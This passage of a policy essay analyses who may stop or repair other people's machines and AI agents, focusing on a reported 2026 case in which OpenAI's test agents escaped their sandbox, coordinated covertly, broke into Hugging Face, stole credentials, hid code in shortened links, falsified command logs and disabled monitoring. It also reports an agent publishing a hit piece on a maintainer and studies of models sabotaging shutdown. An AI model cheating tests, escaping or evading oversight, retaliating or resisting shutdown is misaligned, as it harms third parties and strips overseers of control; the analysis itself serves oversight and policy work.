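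If q is 0.05, r is 0.6 and H is $2,000, the expected benefit is $60 per machine. Suppose that 1% of the machines are critical, such as a computer that runs hospital equipment, and that a failed repair does $1,000,000 of damage on a critical machine and $10,000 on any other. The average damage per failure is then $19,900. If one repair in 1,000 fails, the expected cost is $19.90 per machine, about a third of the expected benefit. If five in 1,000 fail, the expected cost is $99.50, which exceeds the benefit, and the agency should leave the machines alone.

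The benefits and harms balance when about three repairs in 1,000 fail, a rate too low for ordinary testing to detect. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is lower, the agency would need to test about 1,000 randomly chosen machines without a failure. Twenty successful tests in a laboratory would rule out only failure rates above about 14%, and laboratory machines aren't a random sample of the ones people use.

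The Coreflood deletions come closest to a large field test. If the 19,000 commands counted as separate tests, the absence of reported harm would put the failure rate below about one in 6,000. But computers in one organisation tend to be set up alike, so their results may not be independent. Counting each of the 24 organisations as one test would rule out only failure rates above about 12%. The right upper limit is somewhere between these two figures, which are far apart.

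An agency could start with a few hundred machines and wait for complaints before continuing. This would catch a bad command early, but only if the owners knew whom to complain to. It would also give the attackers time to react.

Critical machines are 1% of the total but account for half of the expected damage, so knowing which ones they are would help more than a modest improvement in testing. If the agency could leave them out, the cost would fall to $50 per machine even at the higher failure rate, and acting would again be worth the cost. This is a practical reason to ask owners first.

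The benefit is just as uncertain. If only a fifth of the repairs lasted, the benefit would fall to $20, about the same as the cost at the lower failure rate. A command that owners can undo by restarting the machine, like the FBI's block on the KV routers, would lower r but might lower D much more. H should include only harm that the repair prevents. If a gang can attack the same victims another way, as Qakbot's operators allegedly did, H may be far below $2,000.

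### Who gains and who bears the risk

Someone who thinks a repair needs the owner's consent can accept all of these figures and still object to adding them together, because the total lets a benefit to some people offset a risk to others. At the lower failure rate, the hospital faces an expected loss of $1,000 so that strangers can gain $60. The average looks good only because most other owners have less to lose. Compensation would cover the hospital's financial losses, but it could not undo an injury to a patient.

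The strangers never agreed to their risk either. In the example, each infected machine left alone exposes them to $100 of expected harm (q × H).

The objection has less force when the owner is also the likely victim. Ransomware gangs went on to attack companies that had Qakbot on their networks, so those companies got much of the benefit of removing it. The owner of a router in the KV botnet gained very little, because the hackers wanted the router's connection and not the household's data. If the repair had ruined the router, the owner would have paid for a new one, even though the repair was meant to protect a power company or a military network from China.

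## How the AI agents that broke into other systems in 2026 were stopped

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The agents ran on OpenAI's own computers, so OpenAI could have switched them off at any time, whereas the FBI had to access strangers' routers to deal with the KV botnet. OpenAI began switching the agents off six days after Hugging Face had ended the attack.

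OpenAI was using ExploitGym to test how well models can find and exploit weaknesses in software, and had turned off some safeguards to see what the models could do. The agents were not permitted to use the internet or contact one another, and some had mistakenly been given impossible tasks. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two staff members of that research organisation and one from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents communicated through an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

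Hugging Face thinks the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored so they could cheat. The agents had already worked out how to produce correct answers without doing the tasks, but their written reasoning shows they expected the scorer to check how they got those answers. As METR understands it, OpenAI never built that check, so the agents could have cheated without attacking anyone.

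### The warnings OpenAI already had

OpenAI had several earlier chances to stop its agents. In its technical report of August 26, OpenAI says that an internal team noticed agents using a message board and gaining forbidden internet access in late May. On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on the research network. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym test, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

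The agents had taken over an internal server that supplied them with software, and on July 4 they overloaded it. The next day staff found an administrator account that the agents had created, took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI told the maker of the server software about the weakness on July 6. When it restarted its cybersecurity tests on July 7, the leaders in charge of incident response still did not know about the message board or understand its importance. Agents were back on the internet within about a day.

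Specialists had seen the activity and knew which test was causing it, whereas owners of infected routers often don't know that anything is wrong. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, count these as multiple missed chances. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

### From the break-in to OpenAI's announcement

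| Date in July (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8, 00:06 | Agents reach the public internet |
| 11, 04:38 | Agents obtain internal data from a Hugging Face production server |
| 13, 14:14 | Last recorded action, after Hugging Face cut network access |
| 16 | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 17 | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected |
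| 19, 12:03 | An alert at OpenAI reports unusual activity on its own systems |
| 19, 17:37 | OpenAI begins stopping the tests |
| 20 | The two companies connect their investigations |
| 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

Hugging Face hasn't given the hour when it noticed the intrusion. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on a Thursday, the company said it had detected the intruder "earlier this week", after the intruder had moved through its systems over a weekend. That suggests Monday, July 13, about two days after the agents first obtained internal data. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, several monitoring systems had picked up signs of the attack, but nobody had connected these signs or given them a high enough priority. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches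 staff within minutes on any day of the week.

Hugging Face stopped the attack by making changes to its own systems. It closed the weaknesses, removed the agents' access, rebuilt the affected machines and revoked stolen credentials. Warnings had not stopped the agents. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, an investigation by outside researchers, found that the agents ignored clear signs from Hugging Face that the data they were taking was sensitive.

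Hugging Face may not have ended the attack alone. Recorded actions had already fallen from 7,677 on July 11 to 3,892 on July 12. METR found that many of the agents' runs ended early on July 12 but could not find out why. If OpenAI's software ended those runs on a schedule, the attack was losing agents before Hugging Face cut off the rest.

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the providers' safeguards, which were meant to stop attackers, blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) explains that staff instead used GLM 5.2, a model they could run themselves. Hugging Face says that the AI analysis took hours, where people would usually have needed days. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access to its programme for trusted defenders.

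### A week without a suspect

For about a week, Hugging Face could tell that the intruder was an AI system, but not which model it used or who was running it. It reported the case to the police. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to ask about the intrusion as a possible victim itself.

The alert at OpenAI on July 19 was about agents attacking OpenAI's own research systems, not Hugging Face. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to have them revoked, but Hugging Face had already revoked two of them because its intruder had used them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) points out that this is how OpenAI discovered it was the source of the intrusion. Hugging Face then reported that its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server. It isn't clear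 whether anyone at Hugging Face had recognised the name before OpenAI got in touch.

So the identification depended partly on luck. If the agents had left OpenAI's own systems alone, the company might not have connected its tests to a break-in already in the news for some time. Hugging Face had protected itself, but until July 19 it could not stop the same agents from attacking others.

OpenAI took more than five and a half hours after the alert to begin stopping the tests. During that time, the agents stole credentials and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. They also gained full control of a machine outside their test environment. An agent completed its assigned task three minutes before staff began the shutdown.

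OpenAI says that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but staff received an alert on June 27 and let the test continue. The more important change may be a new rule that staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. If they had followed this rule on July 19, they would have paused the tests about two hours before the agents stole the credentials. In August OpenAI was also developing tools to find and halt tests across the company.

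The full shutdown took longer. OpenAI reported on July 23 that it had stopped all work using that family of research models. It stopped training and running the main one on July 25. On July 29 it found another version still in use, which shows that a company may not know everywhere a model is running even when it owns every machine involved.

### Did anyone act on another party's system?

There is no public evidence that anyone entered OpenAI's systems to stop the agents. Hugging Face could hardly have done so before July 20, because it didn't know where the agents were. But OpenAI and Hugging Face each acted on a third party's system, and neither has fully explained who gave permission.

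The agents that attacked Hugging Face had taken over an application on the servers of Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it as a base for the attack. Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from this base during its "counter-intervention to stop the intrusion", according to its timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). It used these logs to reconstruct about 17,600 actions.

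Hugging Face does not explain how it got the logs. Modal said that the application belonged to a customer, was open to the public, and was designed to run code submitted by anyone. Modal didn't mention handing over logs or shutting the application down. Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face corrected its account on July 30 to say that an unknown third party had set up the application. If Hugging Face didn't know who the owner was, it probably hadn't asked the owner directly for the logs. Modal may have supplied them or passed on a request to the owner.

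If Hugging Face fetched the logs itself, it could argue that it was free to do so because the application was open to everyone. That argument is awkward for the victim of an intrusion, because the agents had used the same open access to get into the application. Copying logs would still have been much less intrusive than deleting files or shutting the application down.

OpenAI's agents had stored files in somebody's account on another company's platform, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. The agents had found the account's credentials on the public internet. OpenAI used what it calls "a controlled process" to preserve the files and remove them. It doesn't say whether the platform or the account's owner agreed, though the platform may well have cooperated. Removing files that one's own agents left behind is easier to defend than most uninvited repairs, but it still changes someone else's account.

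It is also unsettled whether the break-in was a crime. Schneier asks why prosecutors aren't charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and compares the case to the Internet Worm of 1988, another experiment that escaped. Several of the Act's offences require intentional access, which may be hard to prove against a company that never meant its agents to leave the test. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its police complaint.

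### Who else was affected, and when they heard

Hugging Face was the most serious of several cases. OpenAI (2026) said on July 28 that the agents had also used leaked credentials to get into four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more during other tests. It was still notifying the services' owners. On May 26, more than six weeks before the July break-in, other agents had used leaked credentials to set up a relay on Hugging Face. OpenAI has found no evidence that the two events are connected.

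In September, a report on the website Collusion.wiki also revealed that OpenAI's internal agents had used several other organisations' websites, without permission, to share answers to test questions. The founders of Parse, a startup, did not learn until September 11 that some of these agents had tried to use its product in June, though such an attempt is much less serious than a break-in.

While looking into this, the Parse team and other researchers found traces of the Hugging Face attack on a public link-shortening service, where the agents had hidden pieces of code in almost a million links. The researchers reassembled the pieces into more than 80,000 programs and other messages, some of which contained stolen credentials. Hugging Face had already revoked the credentials and knew that the agents had used link shorteners, but it didn't know about these links. Stopping the agents had not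 removed the links, which had stayed online for more than two months. OpenAI learned about them from the researchers on September 24.

Anthropic has also disclosed intrusions by its own agents, and the European Commission has reportedly asked both companies how they contain the models they test.

### An agent with no known operator

In February 2026 an AI agent submitted a change to matplotlib, a widely used software library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain it, rejected the change. The agent then published a blog post attacking him by name.

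The agent hadn't broken into anything, and Shambaugh found out about the post almost at once, but the person responsible was hard to find. The agent used the name MJ Rathbun and ran on free software that anyone could install on their own computer, so Shambaugh couldn't call a company and ask it to stop a test.

The operator contacted Shambaugh about a week later, still anonymously, and described the agent as a social experiment. According to Shambaugh, the operator had kept the agent running for six days after the attack and had switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything it was doing. OpenAI, by contrast, had records of its agents' commands and reasoning.

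Hugging Face could protect itself by cutting off its own network, but Shambaugh had no similar option because the post was on a website he didn't control. The services hosting the agent's accounts could have suspended them without knowing who the operator was, but the agent would have kept running, and its operator could have opened new accounts.

### Response times compared

| Case | Time to notice | Time to identify the operator | Time to stop the agents |
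|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's software server, June | About a day | Known from the start | About 9 days, when OpenAI took the server offline |
| Hugging Face, July | About 2 days, judging by its statement | About another week | About 58 hours on its own systems |
| OpenAI as operator, July | 11½ days after the agents reached the internet | Another day to learn that they had attacked Hugging Face | Over 5½ hours from the alert to the start of the shutdown |
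| Parse, June | About 3 months | Known when Parse heard of the attempt | The attempt was long over |
| matplotlib, February | Almost at once | About a week, and then only anonymously | At least 6 days, by the operator's choice |

*Times to stop the agents run from the first known intrusion or publication unless the table says otherwise.*

Those who noticed an agent soonest were not always those best able to stop it, though there are too few cases to support a general rule and the starting points differ. Shambaugh noticed fastest but could do the least to stop the agent. OpenAI had the most power over its agents but took longer than Hugging Face to notice the July attack. In June, OpenAI noticed within about a day but let the test continue.

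Hugging Face's response was the most effective of these, and the company didn't need to know who the operator was. It worked because the agents had to keep using Hugging Face's systems to get what they wanted. A two-day delay would have been too long if they had needed only a single visit, or if they had been trying to destroy data instead of looking for help with a test.

### What the companies' accounts leave out

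Most of these times come from the companies, whose accounts don't always agree. In noze's summary of Hugging Face's timeline, the agents were running commands on the Modal application with full control by 04:01 on July 9. OpenAI dates the first code the agents ran there to 08:30 that day. The companies may be using different logs or definitions. A gap of a few hours is small for an attack that lasted days, but it would matter in judging whether a faster response could have prevented the break-in.

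METR and Redwood Research provided the main outside check, mostly studying what the agents did from July 7 to 13. Their assignment did not cover the signals in May, the attack on OpenAI's own systems on July 19, or OpenAI's response, including its investigation and repairs. They did not see OpenAI's report before it was published, so they could not confirm its claims about who noticed what.

The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. About 7% of the transcripts they evaluated were partly false because the agents recorded in them had found a way to make it look as if they had run different commands. All the falsification the researchers saw was small in scale. METR took no payment except free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000.

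OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report. METR says that, except where the report notes otherwise, nothing important to its conclusions was removed. It also admits that some decisions about wording and redactions were influenced by its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. METR deserves credit for admitting this, but it shows the weakness of letting a company decide whether it will be investigated at all. According to The Decoder, METR has since called for independent investigators to get more access, including the ability to search training data for similar incidents.

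The most important gap is that OpenAI hasn't explained why the staff on call on June 27 thought the test could continue, or who decided to restart the tests on July 7, two days after finding that agents had taken over a server. In August it said it was still reviewing how it responds to such incidents. Other companies that test powerful models could learn more from those two decisions than from the details of the break-in.

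## How an AI agent differs from an infected computer

The arguments for repairing other people's computers depend on the owner having no use for the malware, and on somebody being able to remove it without changing the rest of the machine. Neither can be safely assumed for an AI agent, because an agent is usually doing a job that somebody gave it, and the same model does both the job and the harm.

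### What the operator would want

People who defend uninvited repairs often assume that the owner would agree. *AntibIoTic* (2017), a proposal for taking control of insecure household devices to protect them, suggests that less expert owners might welcome the help, because they may be breaking the law if a device they failed to protect joins an attack.

An operator chose to run the agent, so an outsider can't presume that the operator would want it stopped. Sometimes the operator would. *Rogue AI is already here* (Krueger, 2026) mentions a safety director at Meta whose agent deleted her email. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira et al., 2026) describes an agent that deleted its owner's entire mail server because somebody else had asked it to. Either owner would presumably have thanked anyone who stopped the agent in time. But the person running MJ Rathbun left it on for six days after it attacked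 Scott Shambaugh, and OpenAI let its test continue after the alert in June.

Many cases probably fall in between. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) notes that a rogue agent need not be malicious, and may be pursuing its assigned goal by methods that exceed its authority. An operator who asked for a market report might be appalled to learn that the agent had broken into a competitor's server to write it. An outsider can reasonably presume that this operator wants the break-in to stop, but not that they want the agent switched off, which would also stop its other work for them.

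The victims have a claim to protection even without presumed consent. An operator who knows about the harm and leaves the agent running is more like the person who infected a router than the router's owner, which makes self-defence easier to argue. The criminal law may draw a similar line. Tech Policy Lab's *Legal gray area surrounds AI models launching cyberattacks, Co-Director says* (2026) quotes Ryan Calo, who thinks prosecutors would have to show that the operator was at least reckless. But an outsider who sees only the attack usually can't tell a reckless operator from an ignorant one.

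### No foreign code to delete

When the FBI deleted the KV malware from a router, the household could keep using the router as before. A misbehaving agent may contain nothing comparable for an outsider to delete. Its operator can rewrite its instructions, but an outsider who shuts it down also stops its useful work, which is closer to disabling a device than to removing malware.

An outsider can sometimes take away a permission instead. Perez (2026) explains in *The Law of Stop* that a model only produces output, such as a request to send an email, and a separate program uses an account or password to carry out the request. Because that program is conventional software, revoking the password or closing the account will stop it from carrying out the request, whatever the model produces. For example, a supplier can lock an agent out of its database without touching the operator's computer,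 and the agent can still draft letters for its operator.

A hijacked agent is more like an infected machine. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) describes worms made of text or images that could take over one agent and spread to others through the channels agents use to communicate. Such a worm is foreign to the agent, and the operator almost certainly wants it removed. The paper suggests that whoever runs the channel could take the worm down, which again changes nothing on the operators' computers.

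### Telling a harmful act from a normal one

The FBI could send its PlugX command to thousands of computers because the command targeted one known piece of malware. A misbehaving agent may leave no fixed trace to target. An agent that logs in with a valid password and copies ten thousand customer records might be making a backup or stealing them, and the commands could be identical. Whether it is theft depends on whose records they are and what the operator was entitled to ask for.

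Perez describes agents that drift into violations through a series of small actions that each seem sensible. In a study by Dhodapkar and Pishori that Perez cites, a monitor detected 94.7% of violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. This is encouraging for operators, who can watch every step, but a stranger sees only the steps that reach their own system. The detection rate also doesn't measure how often such a monitor would stop an agent that was doing nothing wrong.

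The owner of an infected router can rarely say anything useful about the malware, but an AI agent's operator can explain what the agent was supposed to do, which is a reason to ask the operator first. Somebody still has to check the answer, because operators may lie and, as METR found at OpenAI, agents can falsify the record of their own commands.

A company that finds a stranger's agent in its database knows that it never let the agent in, and can lock it out whatever it was trying to do. The agent's purpose matters much more to someone who wants to shut it down altogether.

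### Stopping an agent halfway

The owners of the infected computers lost nothing when Coreflood was interrupted, because the malware was there for someone else's benefit. But suppose an agent pays a company's suppliers and records each payment afterwards. If someone stops it between those steps, the payment will be missing from the records, and whoever takes over may pay the supplier twice. If an agent is moving files to a new server and deleting the originals as it goes, stopping it could leave some files on the old server and the rest on the new one.

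Perez compares this with shutting down a chemical plant, where cutting the power at the wrong moment can cause the accident the operators wanted to prevent. American safety law therefore allows an orderly shutdown even when a court has ordered the work to stop. The EU's AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to halt it "in a safe state", but Perez notes that the Act doesn't define a safe state.

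Stopping an agent also doesn't undo its earlier actions. Its emails have gone out, and other systems may still carry out its orders and scheduled tasks. Banks can reverse some payments, and Chan and colleagues would like similar ways to undo other actions by agents. They admit that nobody can undo a physical injury caused by a robot, and they worry that developers and users would supervise agents less carefully if somebody else could always reverse the mistakes.

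The best moment to stop an agent therefore depends on what it is doing. If it is deleting a hospital's records, it should be stopped immediately, because a partial deletion is better than a complete one. If it is only sending too many requests to a website, it can finish paying the suppliers before it is stopped, but an outsider often won't know about those payments.

### How an agent may respond

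Malware can resist removal too, as Conficker did by disabling updates, but generally in ways its author programmed. An agent may respond in a way its operator never planned. Perez reports an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, even when the researchers had explicitly told them to allow the shutdown. Most models resisted more often when the researchers put that instruction in the system prompt, which is supposed to take priority over the user's messages.

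The situations were artificial, and the models are now more than a year old. Perez adds that models in such experiments often suspect they are being tested. In a benchmark built from realistic, harmless scenarios, resistance to shutdown was among the less common kinds of misbehaviour, at about 16%. That is far below 97%, but high enough that anyone who intervenes should plan for resistance.

An agent can also retaliate over a much smaller obstacle than a shutdown. One published an attack on Shambaugh after he had only rejected some code. The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* reconstructs the agent's activity and finds that it published the attack eight hours into a 59-hour stretch of work. Shambaugh took the regular activity, day and night, as good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously, but he couldn't tell whether its operator had told it to retaliate against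 people who got in its way.

Agents can also be too obedient. One agent that Shapira and colleagues studied shut itself down, deleted its files and transferred its administrative privileges at the request of a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. No operator could safely rely on an agent that shuts down for anyone who asks, although such obedience might help someone trying to stop a dangerous agent.

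### Giving instructions to someone else's agent

Researchers have studied defences that feed instructions to a hostile agent, and *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (2024) acknowledges that they raise legal and ethical challenges. One is that the agent's operator hasn't consented to the defender directing it. The defender could reply that they never entered the operator's computer, much as the FBI's substitute server only answered the machines infected with Coreflood that contacted it.

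American law doesn't clearly settle whether that reply would work. Cornell Policy Review's *Ignore Prior Instructions* argues that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is poorly suited to cases in which someone steers another person's agent through text, because the agent already has access and the person steering it never enters the system directly. The article calls for a broader law against attackers who do this. Such a law could also apply to defenders unless Congress made an exception.

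It is equally unclear who would pay for any damage. If an agent deletes its operator's files because of a defender's instruction, the operator can blame the defender, who will reply that the operator's agent attacked first. The files might also belong to a bystander. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face worked from somebody else's application.

Shapira and colleagues similarly ask who is to blame for the deleted mail server, whether the person who made the request, the agent, the owner who hadn't set up access controls, or the developers who had given the agent unrestricted access. They leave the question open. A defender who only told an agent to stop would at least be easier to excuse than one who told it to delete something.

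### A model the provider can withhold

Many AI agents are easier to stop than malware because they need a response from a hosted model before each decision. The model provider can refuse to respond, which doesn't require entering the operator's computer. This can work even on an agent that would resist a shutdown, because the operator's program can't work out a way around the refusal without a model.

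It can also affect far too many people. On June 12, 2026, the American government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Perez explains that Anthropic had no way to separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone and didn't fully restore access until July 1. Suspending a single operator's account should be much easier, if somebody can identify the account. Hugging Face didn't know for about a week which model its intruder was using.

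Some operators don't depend on any one provider. MJ Rathbun's operator switched between models from several companies, so the agent might have kept running even if one company had refused to serve it. Others download a model's weights, the files that let them run it on their own computers. Shambaugh points out that the big companies' safeguards don't help with models run this way.

### Three invented cases

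Three hypothetical agents have all broken into other people's accounts. A furniture retailer runs one of them on a commercial provider's model. The agent was supposed to compare prices, but it used a leaked password to read a supplier's database.

An unknown person runs another agent from a rented server and pays for a hosted model under a false name. This agent collects members' personal details from the websites of small clubs.

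The remaining agent runs on downloadable weights and has no operator in charge. The person who set it up to earn money has died, which *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) mentions as one way an agent could outlast its owner. The agent pays for its own servers and breaks into cloud accounts when it runs short of computing power. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) uses this term for an agent that can obtain the resources it needs and keep running without ongoing human participation.

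| View | The retailer's hosted agent | The unknown person's agent | The agent with no operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the owner may change the machine | The supplier locks the agent out and asks the retailer to stop it | The clubs protect their own sites and ask the hosting company to pass on a warning | Nobody can consent for the operator, but server owners may act on their own machines |
| Anyone able to may act | Hard to justify, because the retailer is easy to reach | Easier to justify if the thefts continue, but the outsider may hit the wrong customer's server | No operator's wishes to override, but the agent may restart elsewhere |
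| Cut it off, don't alter it | The model provider suspends the account, which also stops the agent's legitimate work | The hosting company disconnects the server, or the model provider closes the account; the operator may open new ones | Hosting companies can disconnect servers, but no model provider can refuse service |
| The state, with a court's permission | A court can hear the retailer before it orders anything | Police can seek a warrant if the server is in their country | Police can seek a warrant for each server they find, but have no operator to notify |
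| Licensed companies | Outside the American programme, unless the retailer is a foreign criminal group | Covered only if the operator belongs to such a group | Unclear whether an agent with nobody behind it could count as a group |

The retailer's case is the easiest, because most of these views recommend phoning the retailer. If the retailer refused to act, the state might want to go to the retailer's model provider. According to the German broadcaster DW, the two sponsors of a bill in Congress want the Department of Homeland Security to be able to order a company to shut down an out-of-control model.

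It matters whose consent counts for the rented server, because the hosting company owns the machine and the unknown person is its customer. The company can disconnect the server under its contract. Someone who believes that only the owner may change a machine could accept this, though it might harm other customers if they share the hardware.

A warrant for that server would need a different legal basis from the warrants in the FBI's router operations. The botnet provision in Rule 41 wouldn't apply, because this operator is using one server they paid for. An ordinary warrant would probably be enough if the server is in the United States.

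The case for private action seems strongest when an agent has no operator, but an outsider would first have to establish that it has none. MJ Rathbun's operator, for example, stayed silent for about a week before coming forward. Chan and colleagues list as an open question which organisations should respond to incidents involving agents that people run locally.

Shutting down one server may do little to stop an AI agent, even when nobody is in charge of it. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) describes agents on decentralised computing networks, each holding secret keys that even the person who deployed it can't extract. Model providers, hardware makers, computing networks and investors share responsibility for such an agent, but none of them can stop it. If it runs out of money, anyone can restart it by paying its costs.

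*Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) proposes giving an untraceable agent a new owner. If the agent's software is on a server that only one person or company uses, that user would become the owner. If it is on a large cloud company's servers, the agent could go to whoever first gains access and takes custody, and a government or charity could offer a bounty when the agent isn't otherwise worth claiming. The new owner could then consent to a shutdown.

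But this rule would also reward people for getting into agents that may still have an operator, and someone who claimed a profitable agent would have a reason to keep it running. Fagan is mostly concerned with untaxed income and idle property. One of his examples is an automated newsletter whose ownership records have been lost. The rule would be much riskier for an agent that breaks into cloud accounts, unless the person claiming it had to stop the break-ins first.

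## Who could stop an AI agent that someone else runs

Most AI agents have an operator, and they also depend on a model, a server, an internet connection and websites that give them access. Whoever supplies one of these can stop at least part of what an agent does. Courts and regulators usually can't stop an agent directly, but they can give orders to the people who can.

### The operator

An operator can stop its own agent without anyone's permission and can find out what the agent is doing. In July 2026, OpenAI still took more than five and a half hours after an alert to begin stopping its tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, describes a faster system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), adds that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model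 has reached the internet.

On November 9, OpenAI had also announced Control Room, which its *Safety* page describes as a new way to "track and stop AI workloads". Tracking matters because in July the company found a version of the model still in use several days after it thought it had stopped every version.

The 35 seconds start only when somebody gives the order. On June 27 the people on call knew which test had set off the alert and let it continue, so a faster switch would have made no difference. The automatic stop may be the bigger improvement, because it doesn't wait for anyone to decide. But it relies on monitoring, which agents can interfere with. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, describes the state attorney general's claim that OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to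 suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

An operator may also not want to stop, since a halt delays its work and costs it money. OpenAI did accept some delay and expense in August, when it paused training. Its largest planned training runs of one kind were still on hold after the pause, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). But its promise to halt development of a model that becomes too dangerous is voluntary, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (2026). The EU's AI Act requires leading developers to have a safety policy of this kind.

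### The model provider

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that someone was using its Claude models to break into other organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. According to LexisNexis (2025), over the next ten days Anthropic investigated, banned the accounts it had identified, notified the affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

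Anthropic could ban the group without a court's permission because it was refusing service to its own customers. The ban probably hurt the group a good deal, because the AI had been doing 80–90% of the work. Still, ten days is a long time if some of the accounts stayed open. Anthropic may have feared, as the FBI did with the Exchange servers, that acting too early would warn the attackers.

Banned customers can open new accounts or switch to a model with downloadable weights. But many people use such models through an inference provider, a company that hosts and runs them, and it can refuse service too. OpenAI's October 2026 policy paper *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to require developers, inference providers, businesses that offer AI products, and users to secure the systems they control. Even then, no provider could cut off an agent whose operator runs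 the weights at home.

A provider judges customers mostly by what they ask the model to do, and defenders often ask for the same things as attackers. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the July attack, commercial providers' safeguards blocked its requests. If a provider suspended accounts over such requests, it could cut off a victim during an attack.

### The cloud host and the internet provider

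A hosting company can usually disconnect a server under its contract with the customer, without knowing which model the agent uses or what it is for. This would stop an agent running on that server, but any copies it had made elsewhere would keep running.

None of the companies involved in the 2026 cases has described a host stopping a customer's agent. Modal came closest to having to decide whether to intervene, when the agents that attacked Hugging Face were using a customer's application on Modal's servers. Only the harm to others would have justified shutting down the application, and the customer would have been in the same position as the owner of an infected router.

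An internet provider can put a household with a misbehaving agent in a walled garden, as it would for an infected camera. If the agent runs on a computer in the home, this cuts it off from other people's systems. If it runs on a rented server, it keeps running, and the only effect may be that the household can no longer tell it to stop. Providers would also have trouble finding the right households. A camera that suddenly floods a stranger with traffic is easy to notice, but an agent that opens web pages and logs in to accounts can look much like a person doing the same.

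### The website and *Amazon v. Perplexity*

Hugging Face ended the July attack by shutting the agents out of its own systems, and nobody disputes its right to do that. Amazon has been trying to keep out an agent that its customers send.

Comet, a web browser made by the startup Perplexity, has an assistant that can shop for its user. The assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Amazon told Perplexity before and after the launch that its agents were not allowed in the store. But Comet didn't send websites a label showing that an agent was active, which Amazon could have used to block it. The companies disagree about whether Perplexity knowingly altered the label after Amazon blocked the assistant.

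Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar California law. In March 2026 a district judge, who had indicated it was a close call, ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant out of Amazon's store while the case continued. The Ninth Circuit suspended that order and then cancelled it on August 4 in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026).

The decision depends on who "accesses" Amazon's computers. The Act applies to "whoever" does so intentionally, which the judges took to mean a person or company. The assistant is neither, so they treated it as a tool and asked who was using it. The browser on the user's computer connected to Amazon, and Perplexity's servers never did, so the judges concluded that the user was accessing Amazon with the assistant's help. They added that courts should read an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's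 favour, and that Amazon's interpretation might make ordinary shoppers criminals for helping Perplexity get in.

In August Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused on September 10, MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported. The lawsuit isn't over, because the judges ruled only on the temporary ban and sent the case back to the district court.

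Amazon may still block the assistant if it can recognise it, and may enforce its terms of service against its own customers. For now, though, it cannot use hacking law against the company that makes the agent. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) lists other claims that the judges left open, including breach of contract and interference with property. It also advises companies not to let their own servers connect directly to the websites their agents visit, which is good legal advice but would not make the agents safer.

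The ruling probably wouldn't protect OpenAI. No customer had sent the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and they were running on OpenAI's own computers, so OpenAI would be the tool's user. Whether OpenAI accessed Hugging Face intentionally is a separate question.

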